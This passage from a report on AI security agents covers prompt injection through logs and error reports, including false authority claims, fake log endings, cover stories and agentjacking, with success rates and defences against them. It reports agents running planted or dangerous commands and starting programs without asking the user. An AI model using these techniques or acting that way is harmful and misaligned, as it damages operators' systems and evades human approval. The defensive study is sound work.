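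These results are a limited guide to how security defenders would behave. The applications had no faults of their own, so there was no evidence of a real fault to weigh against the attacker's explanation. Every remedy weakened the system, and none cut off a legitimate user. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of operations agents, notes that this study tests telemetry manipulation directly, while much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents with tools.

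Still, the method could produce other induced responses. Suppose Marlow gives an agent its web shop's logs and permission to change the firewall. An attacker could cause errors and plant a note that blames them on the payment provider and recommends blocking the provider's address. Checking for a completed handshake wouldn't help, because the agent would block an address named in the note rather than the sender's. How often this would work is unknown. Pasquini and colleagues expect their techniques to work against AI-run security operations centres but leave the testing to later work.

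### Hiding an attack from a model that only reads

Pandey and Bhujang studied a more limited risk. Their model, GPT-4o-mini, had no tools, so it couldn't take any response action. It labelled log entries, summarised them or recommended what to do about them, and the attacker wanted it to overlook an attack. Most of their results therefore concern evasion rather than induced responses, though if the operator let the model close alerts, it would act on the same mistake.

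An experiment combined four kinds of planted text with four ways of presenting the logs and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and the planted text went into one field of each malicious entry. Neither direct orders to ignore earlier instructions nor orders made to look like encoded data ever got a malicious entry labelled harmless.

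False claims of authority worked much better. When the planted text posed as a message from a security administrator who had approved the entry, the model labelled 68% of malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log and supplied a ready-made verdict worked best against summaries. It succeeded 96% of the time, usually because the summary omitted or played down the attack. The model never explicitly labelled an entry harmless in these summaries, so a monitor searching for such labels would have missed every success.

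The simplest arrangement pasted the log fields into the prompt. The others put each field inside tags and told the model not to treat the contents as instructions. One of these also removed suspicious phrases, and another restricted the final output to a fixed set of answers. Average success across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% with the simplest arrangement to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with phrase removal and 11.8% with fixed answers.

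But an attacker won't pick a method at random, and those averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. The table compares the simplest arrangement with fixed answers for the other two.

| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, fixed answers | Fake end of log, no defence | Fake end of log, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling entries | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
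| Writing summaries | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommending action | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

With fixed answers, an attacker who chose the better method for each task would succeed 20% to 38% of the time. For labelling, tags alone cut the success rate of attacks using false authority to 15%, and the arrangement with the best average did worse against those attacks. Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but only after it has read the attacker's text.

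### Newer models

Both studies used models released in 2024 or 2025, and models' resistance to planted text changes quickly. To check older assumptions, Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research on prompt injection. The simulation predicted that direct orders in unprotected logs would hide 92% of attacks, but they hid none from the real model.

In April 2026, Shah gave eight models realistic cloud logs and tools for running commands, and asked them to investigate and fix problems. Thirty-two malicious logs each contained a planted command, often presented as a step from a company's repair manual. Shah ran each log five times per model and intercepted every command before it could do harm. The models also received ten harmless logs.

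| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
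| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The range in the first column is so wide that an operator can learn very little about a particular product from the general claim that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried the planted command, but in about a fifth of runs it tried a dangerous command of its own (second column), which it never did with harmless logs. This is of little use to an attacker who needs a particular weakness, but it may be enough for one who only wants disruption. The figures are approximate because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were.

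Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged planted text in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%, but Opus, unlike Sonnet, sometimes tried the planted command. Gemini 2.5 Pro once noticed a suspicious web address in a command, removed the address and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything cut use of the planted command to under 2% of runs for every model except Llama, which still tried it in 30%. This precaution is useful when an agent only needs to investigate, but it doesn't help operators who want the agent to take action.

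In a more recent study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large cloud company and had models decide which security alerts to close. Canale, like Pandey and Bhujang, measured hidden attacks. Fixed text that gave the model instructions never changed Gemini 4's decision on a case, and it changed the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite's decision only once.

Canale then let an attacking model write text for the fields an intruder would control, see whether the alert was closed, and try again. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised an unusual program for an urgent repair. Canale excluded the alerts that each model closed without any planted text. Of the rest, flash-lite closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt and no more within four attempts.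 That 17% is only 4 of 24 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 37%.

The newer models in these tests are much less likely to obey an attacker's instructions, but a believable lie can still deceive them. Canale observes that telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't protect against such lies, because a false cover story is still data. The model has to judge whether the story is true, as an analyst would judge a suspect's excuse.

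### Error reports and code reviews

In June 2026 the security company Tenet described "agentjacking", an attack on coding agents in everyday use. It exploits Sentry, a popular tool that collects error reports from software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, an attacker can send Sentry a false error report containing commands that look like Sentry's own repair advice. A programmer's coding agent then reads the report and runs the commands.

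According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet found 2,388 organisations that had exposed the identifiers needed to send such reports, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem, but a broader fix is difficult. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the result is better evidence than any simulation would be that agents at real companies act on text from a monitoring tool. The success rate is unknown because it's unclear how many agents read the reports.

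In July 2026, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described "Friendly Fire", a demonstration in which coding agents reviewed the security of someone else's software. Misleading documentation led Anthropic's Claude Code, running models including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a malicious program without asking the user. AI Now Institute concluded that organisations shouldn't use such agents for cyber defence, although the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

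### Filters that look for planted text

Operators can scan log entries for prompt injection before the agent reads them. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on their false diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless entry, which suggests that they were designed to detect something else.

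Shah got similar results with commands planted in logs. Microsoft's detector and an open-source one each caught one of 32, and Google's caught none. The detectors caught the same commands when the surrounding log text was absent, so the timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the commands look routine.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, report a much better filter. Their system can block addresses, stop programs and disable users, and they list getting it to act against a harmless machine as a possible goal for an attacker. A language model first checks whether a log entry only describes an attack or also contains the attacker's instructions. This filter caught 189 of 200 malicious entries (94.5%), compared with 25% when the same model classified them without the filter. It wrongly stopped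 one of 1,000 harmless entries.

Most of the 200 malicious entries were requests for harmful content, taken from public chatbot tests and put into log formats. The rest were disguised versions of such requests. A false diagnosis looks more like a description with a suggested repair, so a filter that searches for instructions might miss it.

The filter is also slow. It raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the team's computer, because an entry that passes requires three model calls. Koutidis and colleagues therefore recommend the system for delayed or human-supervised responses, not for immediate control. Using a smaller model to decide which entries needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of malicious entries caught fell to 58%.

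### Removing strangers' text

AIOpsShield, from Pasquini and colleagues, removes text from outsiders without judging whether it is malicious. It relies on three properties of telemetry. An application produces a limited set of entry types, which the operator can list in advance. Most entries have a regular structure, so software can separate a username, for example, from the rest. The exact words a user typed seldom help to diagnose a fault.

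Before the agent is deployed, the defender runs the attack's tools against the application, with a harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model then writes a template for each affected type of entry. This produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User 12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still link a hundred failures to one username. Staff can read the original entries.

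When the team repeated its attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. This result is weaker than it sounds because the defence had used the attack's own tools to find the fields to protect. A test with a different attack tool would show more about what the setup misses.

AIOpsShield did little damage to the agent's normal work. On 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without the shield and 17 times with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time even without the shield, so a drop in performance couldn't have shown up on those tasks.

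The defence can miss types of log entry that the setup didn't provoke, and entries without a regular structure. Its templates can also be wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues recommend that staff check them. A new version of the application may add log messages that no template covers, so the operator should repeat the setup after each update. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools or other sources of information.

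It also does not remove the events themselves. An attacker can still cause a hundred errors, or fail to log in under someone else's username until the account locks. The agent no longer reads the attacker's explanation, but it still sees the pattern of events and may respond to it.

The third property is also much less reliable in security work. If Marlow's agent has to recognise an attack string in a web request, the words the visitor sent are the evidence, and replacing them with "Request 12" would hide the attack. One compromise is to check the original request against fixed rules and give the agent only the name of the rule it matched. The attacker could still choose which rule to set off, but could no longer write text that the agent would read. The agent would lose the ability to spot attacks that no rule covers, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

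Manivannan and Alharthi propose keeping outsiders' text but separating it from the rest of the log data. Facts that the cloud provider establishes, such as the credential and the source address, would go in one group. File names, browser names and other text from the client would go in another. Software would shorten this text, neutralise special characters and mark it as data. The code that links events together would use only the first group. Their prototype follows only the last of these rules, and they say nobody should put such a system into production until it follows them all.

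Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that marking the text isn't enough. Their tags and warning reduced the success rate of false claims of authority in labelling from 68% to 15%, but a fake end of log still worked against 75% of summaries. Separation probably helps more when ordinary code enforces it, as with the linking of events, than when it depends on the model. The operator can also restrict which actions the agent may take, which limits the damage even if the log text misleads the agent.

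Operators can also make the agent check what it reads. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends comparing independent signals before accepting a diagnosis. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, the planted text blamed missing-page errors on an outdated encryption setting. If that were true, other visitors would have had trouble making encrypted connections, and the agent could have looked for those failures. An attacker may be able to fake them too, so the most useful checks rely on records that outsiders can't affect, such as the list of recent software changes.

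## Deciding which actions are worth automating

Better evidence makes wrong actions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the operator has to decide which actions the defender may take without waiting for a person to approve them. The decision for each action depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much harm a delay would do.

### The break-even rule

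Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, C the cost of a wrong action, and D the extra loss from delaying a right one. If the defender acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, at an average cost of (1 − p) × C. If it waits for a person, the delay only matters when the alarm is true, so the average cost is p × D. Acting at once is cheaper if

p × D > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D)

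Suppose that wrongly blocking an address costs Marlow $20,000 in lost orders, and that leaving a real intruder connected until an analyst responds costs $180,000. Automatic blocking then has the lower expected cost when the chance that the address belongs to an intruder is above 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000), or 10%. Marlow should therefore automate the block even if almost nine out of ten blocks will be mistakes.

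Operators can easily overestimate D, because it covers only the loss that faster action would prevent. If the intruder copied the customer list before the alarm went off, that loss doesn't count. The operator should also subtract any disruption the action causes even when it is right. In the earlier example of the warehouse terminal, isolation did 4 points of damage whether or not the infection was real, and an untreated infection did 20. D is therefore 16, and the threshold is 4 / (4 + 16), the same 20% as before.

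Both costs vary from one machine to the next. In *Achieving automated intrusion response*, Papadaki and Furnell (2006) built a prototype that took an incident's context into account, and showed through worked examples that the same incident could call for different responses. At Marlow, isolating a receptionist's laptop and isolating the order server need separate calculations, even if the same malware signature triggers both.

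### Most alarms are false

The chance that an alarm is true is usually much lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Stefan Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, so each day it produces

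20 × 0.99 ≈ 20 true alarms

999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 2% of the alarms are true, because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 50,000 to one. That is below the 10% threshold, so the block should not be automatic. At Marlow's prices, a day of automatic blocking would cost about $20 million in mistakes and save about $3.6 million.

A detector that caught every attack would still leave p at about 2%. To raise p to 10%, the operator would have to cut false alarms to fewer than 180 a day, a rate of about 0.018%.

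The operator could also require a second check to confirm each alarm. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 18 true and 50 false alarms remain, and p rises to 26%. This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both use the same log field, whatever causes a mistake in one will probably cause the same mistake in the other.

Another option is to automate a milder action, such as asking a user for a second proof of identity. Suppose this costs $50 when it is unnecessary and saves $10,000 when the login is fraudulent. The threshold is then only 0.5%, so an alarm that is right 2% of the time is good enough.

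### An attacker can choose the odds

These calculations treat p as a property of the detector that the operator can measure by counting past mistakes. But anyone who can easily produce the trigger can change p whenever they like.

Suppose Marlow has tuned its port-scan rule so well that it fires ten times a month and is right nine times. At 90%, p is far above the threshold. Then an attacker forges 80 scans from innocent addresses. Together with the month's one ordinary mistake, that makes 81 wrong blocks, and the rule has now cost as much as it saved:

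81 × $20,000 = 9 × $180,000 = $1,620,000

Each scan takes 50 packets, so the attacker has sent 4,000 small packets, less data than a typical phone photo. The 90% was accurate for a quiet month, but it is of very little use for predicting how the rule will perform when somebody is trying to make it fail.

The attacker also chooses C, the cost of a wrongful block. The $20,000 figure is an average over addresses blocked by accident, but an attacker would pick the payment provider on the busiest Saturday of the year. If that block costs $2 million, a single forged scan loses more than the month's savings. The threshold for blocking that address is then about 92%, which the rule didn't reach even in the quiet month.

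Automated defenders trained in simulation can have the same blind spot. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) penalized their reinforcement-learning agent at every time step for each defence it had switched on, and penalized it much more for each target the attacker captured. Without the first penalty, the agent could have earned a perfect score by shutting everything down. The agent outperformed simple rules, including one that reacted directly to alerts. But the false alarms in the simulation were random, and the researchers trained and tested a separate policy for each error rate. An attacker who forges alarms can change the error rate after training and concentrate the errors on the most valuable machine.

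An operator might monitor p and switch automation off whenever p falls too low. This limits the damage, but an attacker can then disable the automated response by setting off enough false alarms, and begin the real intrusion while staff handle everything by hand.

If anyone can forge a trigger, the operator should ignore its historical error rate and work out how much harm an attacker could do by setting it off repeatedly against the worst possible targets. Capping the number of actions limits the total harm. The historical rate is more useful when an attacker would need something scarce, such as a working password, to produce the trigger.

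### How fast intruders move

The case for automation depends on D, which tends to grow as intruders get faster. The usual measure of their speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the network. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018 with an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes. For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions and a record of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

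The table shows how these figures affect the decision to isolate a machine. It assumes that automated isolation takes one minute, that a wrong isolation costs $20,000, and that an intruder who reaches a second machine does $400,000 of extra damage. It also assumes that the intruder is equally likely to break out in any minute, which is a simplification.

| Average breakout time | Time until a person acts | Loss from waiting (D) | Automate if p is above |
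|---|---|---|---|
| 118 minutes | 20 minutes | $59,000 | 25% |
| 29 minutes | 20 minutes | $186,000 | 10% |
| 29 minutes | 19 hours | $386,000 | 5% |
| 27 seconds | 20 minutes | $43,000 | 32% |

The change in breakout time since 2018 lowers the threshold from 25% to 10%. A slow staff response lowers it further, but only to 5%, because D cannot exceed the $400,000 that the breakout costs. So speed alone cannot justify automatic isolation on an alarm that is right 2% of the time.

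In the last row, the threshold goes back up. If intruders typically broke out in 27 seconds, most would have moved to other machines before the automated isolation took effect, so it would save little. Against attacks that fast, the defender has to act within seconds, or the operator has to make it harder to move between machines.

The 19 hours come from an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into its ticketing system, and the institute says AI agents then ran the rest of the attack. According to Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should respond much faster. But even the 19 minutes of detection is about two-thirds of an average breakout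 time.

AI agents are also making breakout time less informative. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes from the server that controls the network's accounts. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. In July an agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, but its executives haven't agreed on a replacement.

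Other companies report the same trend. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first entry to stealing data in 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before. Microsoft found that AI had cut the time needed to find passwords, move between machines and steal data from days to minutes, according to Coker's *Microsoft* (2026).

All these companies sell security products, and the most striking figures describe their fastest cases. Rapid7, another security vendor, found that people still direct most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers' use of AI agents lags behind the technology. CrowdStrike has already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, though Columbus doesn't give the totals. Automated spread isn't new, either. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the WannaCry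 worm reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers on its own, years before language models could carry out attacks.

Overall, the evidence supports automating a response that contains an intruder within a minute or two, if the alarm is reliable enough. The evidence for automating slower work, such as repairs, is much weaker.

### Why attackers can automate more freely

The break-even rule also explains why automation suits attackers better. A failed exploit does them almost no harm, so C and the threshold are both close to zero, and their software can reasonably try anything with a slight chance of working. A defender's mistakes disrupt its own organisation's working systems, so its threshold is higher.

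Dave Chismon of the NCSC made a similar argument in a September 2026 post, which opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, gives the examples of finding the budget to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Better software doesn't solve any of these problems. Martin reports that Chismon thinks some directors would see a defensive mistake that stops the company's IT as hardly better than a successful attack, though they would at least have someone to blame.

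The break-even rule is also hard to apply because, as Chismon points out, defensive work often lacks a clear success signal. Marlow can estimate p only if somebody later finds out which blocks were right. A blocked address may go quiet because the block stopped an intruder or because a customer gave up and ordered elsewhere. If staff count every block without a complaint as a success, they will overestimate p, so they need to investigate a sample of blocks properly.

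Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each action and answer for it. It seems right that a person must answer for each action, but that doesn't require weighing each one separately. A manager can answer for a rule approved in advance, much as a building's owner answers for its sprinklers. If an action does little harm and is easy to undo, approving each case separately adds delay but little accountability. Chismon's argument is strongest for actions like the firewall change, where nobody can estimate C beforehand.

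Chismon recommends starting automation with tools that advise people, on a limited set of systems, where mistakes are easy to undo. Summarising threat intelligence for analysts is one example. Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC said it would soon publish a research agenda on it.

### What hurried patching cost in November

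In November 2026, a series of outages showed how much disruption fast defensive changes can cause. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could fix them. One set of flaws, in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, led to urgent calls for updates in October. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP patching (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The agency said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance, which could describe the same event.

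The link to that month's banking outages is less certain. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patches. JPMorgan Chase, however, described its own problem as a software bug. The other outages that month shouldn't count as evidence about hurried patching. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started to deploy over the summer, and said AI agents weren't the cause. The US aviation regulator's network failure, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, was a separate malfunction.

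Practitioners told Forlini why hurried patching can cause disruption. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Steinhauer still thought patching was worth the disruption, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses.

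In these accounts, staff approved or applied the patches, so the outages are evidence of the harm fast changes can do rather than of how reliable automated defenders are. They suggest that operators underestimate C for changes to working software. A server may fail to restart after a patch, which makes restarting it harder to reverse than it looks. If the operator sends the same faulty patch to a thousand machines, they may all fail together, along with the tools staff would need to repair them.

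Patching within minutes also has little benefit. Rapid7 found that attackers take an average of three days to exploit serious flaws. That is short for a large organisation, but it leaves time to test a patch on one machine for an hour. An operator who learns that attackers are already using a flaw can restrict access to the affected service during the test.

### Ranking the actions

The NCSC post suggests judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria help estimate C, and the operator must weigh them against the value of speed. The table rates common actions at a company like Marlow on this basis, with the best candidates for automation at the top. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that strangers cannot easily forge the trigger.

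| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Value of acting within minutes | Automate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra logs or a copy of memory | Very low | Staff delete the copy | High, because evidence disappears | Yes |
| Ask a user for a second proof of identity | Low | The user responds and carries on | High against stolen passwords | Yes |
| End one connection or login session | Low | The user reconnects, but may lose unsaved work | High | Yes |
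| Slow down or block an outside address for ten minutes | Low to medium, depending on who shares the address | Ends by itself | Medium, because attackers can change address | Yes, except for key partners |
| Isolate an office laptop | Medium | Quick, if staff can still reach it remotely | Very high against malware that spreads | Yes, on strong evidence |
| Disable an ordinary user's account | Medium | Quick, once someone notices | High if an intruder is using it | Sometimes |
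| Isolate a key server or disable an administrator's account | High | Slow, and may need the disabled account | High | Rarely |
| Change a permanent firewall rule or install a patch | High and hard to predict | Uncertain | Usually low | No |
| Close an alert | Possibly very high | Easy, but nobody may know to do it | Almost none | No |
| Wipe or restore a machine | High | Lost data and evidence may be gone for good | Low once staff have isolated the machine | No |

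Closing an alert ranks low as a candidate for automation, even though it disrupts nobody. Leaving a false alert open for another hour wastes only a little staff time, whereas closing a real one may give the intruder weeks in the network. The defender can save most of the same work by moving the least urgent alerts to the bottom of the list instead.

Isolating an infected machine and wiping it are often steps in the same procedure, but isolation is a much better candidate for automation. It stops the malware from spreading, and delaying the wipe after that does little harm beyond leaving the user without the machine for longer. A quick, reversible action can thus give staff time to consider an irreversible one. Similarly, ending a suspicious session and requiring a second proof of identity may make it unnecessary to disable the account.

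The operator has to adjust the ranking for particular machines. Marlow's warehouse terminal is an ordinary computer, but isolating it stops orders from going out, so it should be ranked with the key servers. At three in the morning, when the warehouse is empty and the only analyst is asleep, C is lower and D is higher, so automatic isolation may be worthwhile.

An action ranks lower on the list if an attacker can easily trigger it. If anyone can get a laptop isolated by emailing its owner a file, an attacker can do it to the whole sales team at once. The table gives the harm from one wrong isolation, but forty on the same morning could do Marlow far more than forty times that harm.

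## Limiting what the system may do

Even if Marlow automates the right actions, an attacker could still provoke forty needless isolations in one morning. The company also has to limit which targets the defender may act on, how often it may act and how long each action lasts, and specify what evidence the defender needs before acting.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose writing these limits down in a form borrowed from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in good weather. For a network defender, Kang and colleagues define the domain as a subset of

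A × T × D × P

where A stands for types of asset, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for response actions. Each permission therefore covers a particular action on a particular type of asset at a particular time. In their example, the defender may isolate a test machine by itself but needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service. During maintenance it may only make suggestions, and it may never cancel everyone's credentials at once.

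Somebody has to make these decisions before an attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an "action envelope", a class of reversible actions that an accountable person approves in advance and the software then takes at machine speed. The software needs approval for any other action, even when there is no time to get it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) gives large organisations similar advice, recommending automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible".

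### Protected lists

A protected list names targets that the defender may never act against. Marlow's list might include the payment provider's address, the order server and one administrator account that staff could use to undo mistakes. The list prevents the most damaging responses an attacker could induce, even with perfectly forged evidence, provided that it overrides every kind of block. A learned rule that blocks traffic containing a certain line of text could still cut off the payment provider if the firewall applied the rule before checking the address.

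Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that contains compromised computers and accounts without waiting for staff. Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and addresses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken protection. Expel, which monitors customers' networks, lets them list machines as "Never contain" or "Always contain". If a machine isn't on a customer's list, Expel leaves its containment to the customer. This default is sensible because a list is likely to lack the newest machines.

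Microsoft has good reason to discourage exemptions. Staff can't work without a domain controller, the server that checks logins and stores the accounts on a Windows network. That makes it seem an obvious server to exempt, but it also makes it valuable to intruders. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware. If the defender may never act on that server, it can't stop an intruder who controls it.

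*SENTINEL-RL* instead checks for vital machines by first trying each containment command on a simulated copy of the network and looking for knock-on failures, such as the loss of the only working DNS server. This can protect a machine that nobody remembered to list, as long as the copy is up to date. But the simulation doesn't test whether the evidence behind a command is genuine, so an attacker could still use false evidence to get less important machines isolated.

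### Narrow actions before broad ones

The defender can often stop an attack without shutting off the whole machine or account behind it. For domain controllers, Microsoft Defender now blocks only the network functions an intruder is abusing and leaves the essential ones running (AvivSharon, 2025, *Automatic attack disruption*).

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the defender acts far too broadly. A company's clocks drift after maintenance, so the one-time codes staff use to log in stop working. The defender wrongly treats the burst of failures as an attack with stolen passwords and cancels credentials across the whole organisation. It could have done much less harm by slowing logins or asking for another proof of identity.

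Narrow actions also leave a real intruder more ways to continue an attack. Microsoft describes a ransomware attack on a manufacturer in which Defender contained one account, then two more along with the attacker's device. The attacker then logged in to the domain controller with a fourth account, created earlier, and began encrypting other computers from there. Defender contained that account and restricted the domain controller, which blocked the encryption on the computers Defender protected.

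If the defender moves to a broader action whenever a narrow one fails, an attacker can trigger the broader action by persisting. For example, if Marlow slows logins after five failures and locks the account after twenty, an attacker can lock an employee out by entering fifteen more wrong passwords after the slowdown begins. The broader action should require a different kind of evidence, such as a successful login from an unfamiliar computer.

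### Expiry and hourly caps

Expiry ends an action after a set time unless a person extends it. A cap limits how many actions the defender may take in an hour. Neither works well alone, because an attacker can keep triggering expired actions again if there is no cap, and capped actions still accumulate if they never expire.

Suppose Marlow's defender may isolate five machines an hour, one at a time, for 30 minutes each. However many alarms an attacker forges, the average number of machines isolated is at most

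5 per hour × 0.5 hours = 2.5

At $20,000 per machine-hour, the attacker can do at most $50,000 of damage an hour. That price is far too high for most office laptops, but an attacker would pick the machines that handle orders.

The table compares this, over an eight-hour day, with the same cap and no expiry. It assumes that the attacker uses all five isolations at the start of each hour and that every machine is equally valuable.

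| How isolation ends | Machines isolated in the eighth hour | Cost of the eighth hour | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, after 30 minutes | 5, for half the hour | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Staff release each machine after 4 hours | 20 | $400,000 | $2.6 million |
| Nobody releases them | 40 | $800,000 | $3.6 million |

If isolations never expire and staff release no computers, the day's losses are nine times as large. If Marlow has 200 computers and nobody works at weekends, an attacker who starts on Friday evening can isolate all of them by Sunday morning.

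The cap should apply to any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour, an attacker can trigger five isolations at 9:59 and five more at 10:00, which takes ten machines offline at once. An extension should count as a new isolation, or forged alarms could prolong the first five indefinitely.

The attacker can also isolate the same machine twice an hour, so that it never comes back. If the warehouse terminal costs $200,000 an hour, the worst case becomes

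$200,000 + 1.5 × $20,000 = $230,000 an hour

Marlow could allow only one automatic isolation per machine per day, or set the cap in dollars. Under a budget of $50,000 an hour, the defender could never isolate the terminal automatically, because even half an hour of isolation would cost $100,000.

Both limits weaken the response to a real attack. If ransomware spreads to forty laptops in ten minutes, the defender isolates five and leaves the rest connected. When an isolation expires, an infected machine reconnects even if nobody has dealt with it, and at the Dutch vulnerability institute the first response took 19 hours. Marlow could isolate machines for eight hours at night, but to keep the average at 2.5 isolated machines at a time, it would have to lower the cap to one isolation every 3.2 hours.

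Automatic actions that expire are already available in commercial products. Microsoft has added automatic isolation of workstations to Defender, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation lifts after a defined period unless staff end it sooner. In a customer story it chose to publish, Microsoft says that Defender isolated a workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first alert. The example shows that a temporary action can also be fast.

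A demonstration against Defender shows why caps matter. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, the SANS paper on induced disruption describes how a researcher simulated convincing signs of an attack, and Defender responded by disabling every account in the company directory, including the administrators'. With a cap of five accounts an hour, disabling 200 accounts this way would take 40 hours.

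Microsoft says that Defender takes containment actions only at a confidence level of 99% or higher, based on production data. Like the 90% for Marlow's port-scan rule, that figure offers little reassurance when someone is forging the evidence. Microsoft's advice, as daily.dev reports it, is to keep the feature on and adjust it for each group of devices. A company could also exempt its administrators' accounts, but the exemption would also protect an intruder who stole one of them.

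### Evidence that one outsider could not write

Caps limit the damage that forged evidence can do. The operator can also make forgery harder by requiring two independent pieces of evidence before the system acts. Kang and colleagues recommend this for ransomware. In their example, staff moving data cause many files on a server to change names at once, which looks to the defender like ransomware encrypting them.

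Evidence meant to withstand an attacker has to come from sources that one outsider can't write to. Marlow can check its table of triggers for this, and should count two pieces of evidence as one if the same person could write both. For example, a stranger can email an employee a file that matches a malware signature and also put the malware's name in a log. A better second sign would be a record from Marlow's own network switch that the employee's computer had started contacting machines it normally doesn't. An attacker would probably have to run something on the computer to produce that record, and then isolating the computer would be the right response.

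Microsoft says two independent detection engines raised the alarm at QNET within the same second, but both were reacting to activity on the same computer, so they may not be fully independent.

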